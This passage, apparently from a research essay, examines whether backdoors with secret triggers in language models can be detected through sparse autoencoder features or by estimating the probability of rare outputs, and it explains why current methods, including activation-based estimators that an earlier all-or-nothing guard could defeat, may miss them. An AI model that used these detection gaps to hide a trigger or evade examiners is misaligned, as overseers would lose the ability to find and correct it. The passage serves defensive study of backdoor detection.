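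The list would have to be complete, which is a much stricter requirement than explaining most of what a model does. A sparse autoencoder trained on text without the trigger could reconstruct every ordinary activation perfectly and still have no feature for the trigger.

Current lists of features are far from complete even for ordinary text. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The features left up to 35% of the variation in the activations unexplained. The model could name all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. Newer methods may leave less unexplained.

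About 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, and a feature that responds only to a trigger would look the same. Without examples of a feature being active, an examiner would have to work out its meaning from the weights alone.

The cryptographic results also limit what a complete list of features could achieve. In the networks that Bogdanov and colleagues study, honest and backdoored weights have almost the same distribution, so any list of features computed from them must have almost the same distribution in both cases. No such proof exists for trained backdoors, so a sufficiently complete list might still reveal them.

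### Estimating outputs that are too rare to sample

An examiner may not need to understand every feature if the network's internals can show how likely a bad output is. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this on small models with one, two and four layers. For a chosen token t and a precisely defined distribution of inputs, they tried to estimate

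`P(the model's most likely next token is t)`

The tokens tested had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, as measured by running each model 4.3 billion times. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs, so counting how often a token appeared would nearly always have given an estimate of zero.

One approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the token and weights each one to correct for how the search chose it. If the search draws an input q times as often as the original distribution would, that input counts only 1/q as much. The other approach, which doesn't need an input that produces the token, records the activations just before the output, splits each one into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. From 65,536 recordings this gives about 4.3 billion artificial activations, and the estimate is the share that would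 produce the token.

Importance sampling was more accurate overall. But it requires finding inputs that cause the output, so a secret trigger calls for the same search as in any other kind of testing. This is why Wu and Hilton remained interested in the activation method.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that estimating a token's probability by searching for inputs that produce it often gave zero for the rarest tokens. Their own method moves through the space of activations in steps, each closer to producing the token, and multiplies the probabilities of the steps. When overestimates and underestimates were treated as about equally bad, their method did better than Wu and Hilton's activation method on the one-layer and four-layer models and about the same on the two-layer model. When underestimates were treated as much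 worse, as they would be by most safety examiners, Wu and Hilton's method could do better because it tends to overestimate.

Parulekar and Liu also used small models, and neither paper tested planted backdoors. Both activation methods start from the activations just before the output, so an all-or-nothing guard earlier in the network could defeat them, as it defeats forecasts from test scores. A better method would have to follow the guard's computation through the earlier layers.

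A secret phrase is also far rarer than the outputs in these experiments, which had probabilities as low as about 10^−9. For a random five-token trigger, an examiner would need an estimate accurate enough to distinguish 10^−25 from zero.
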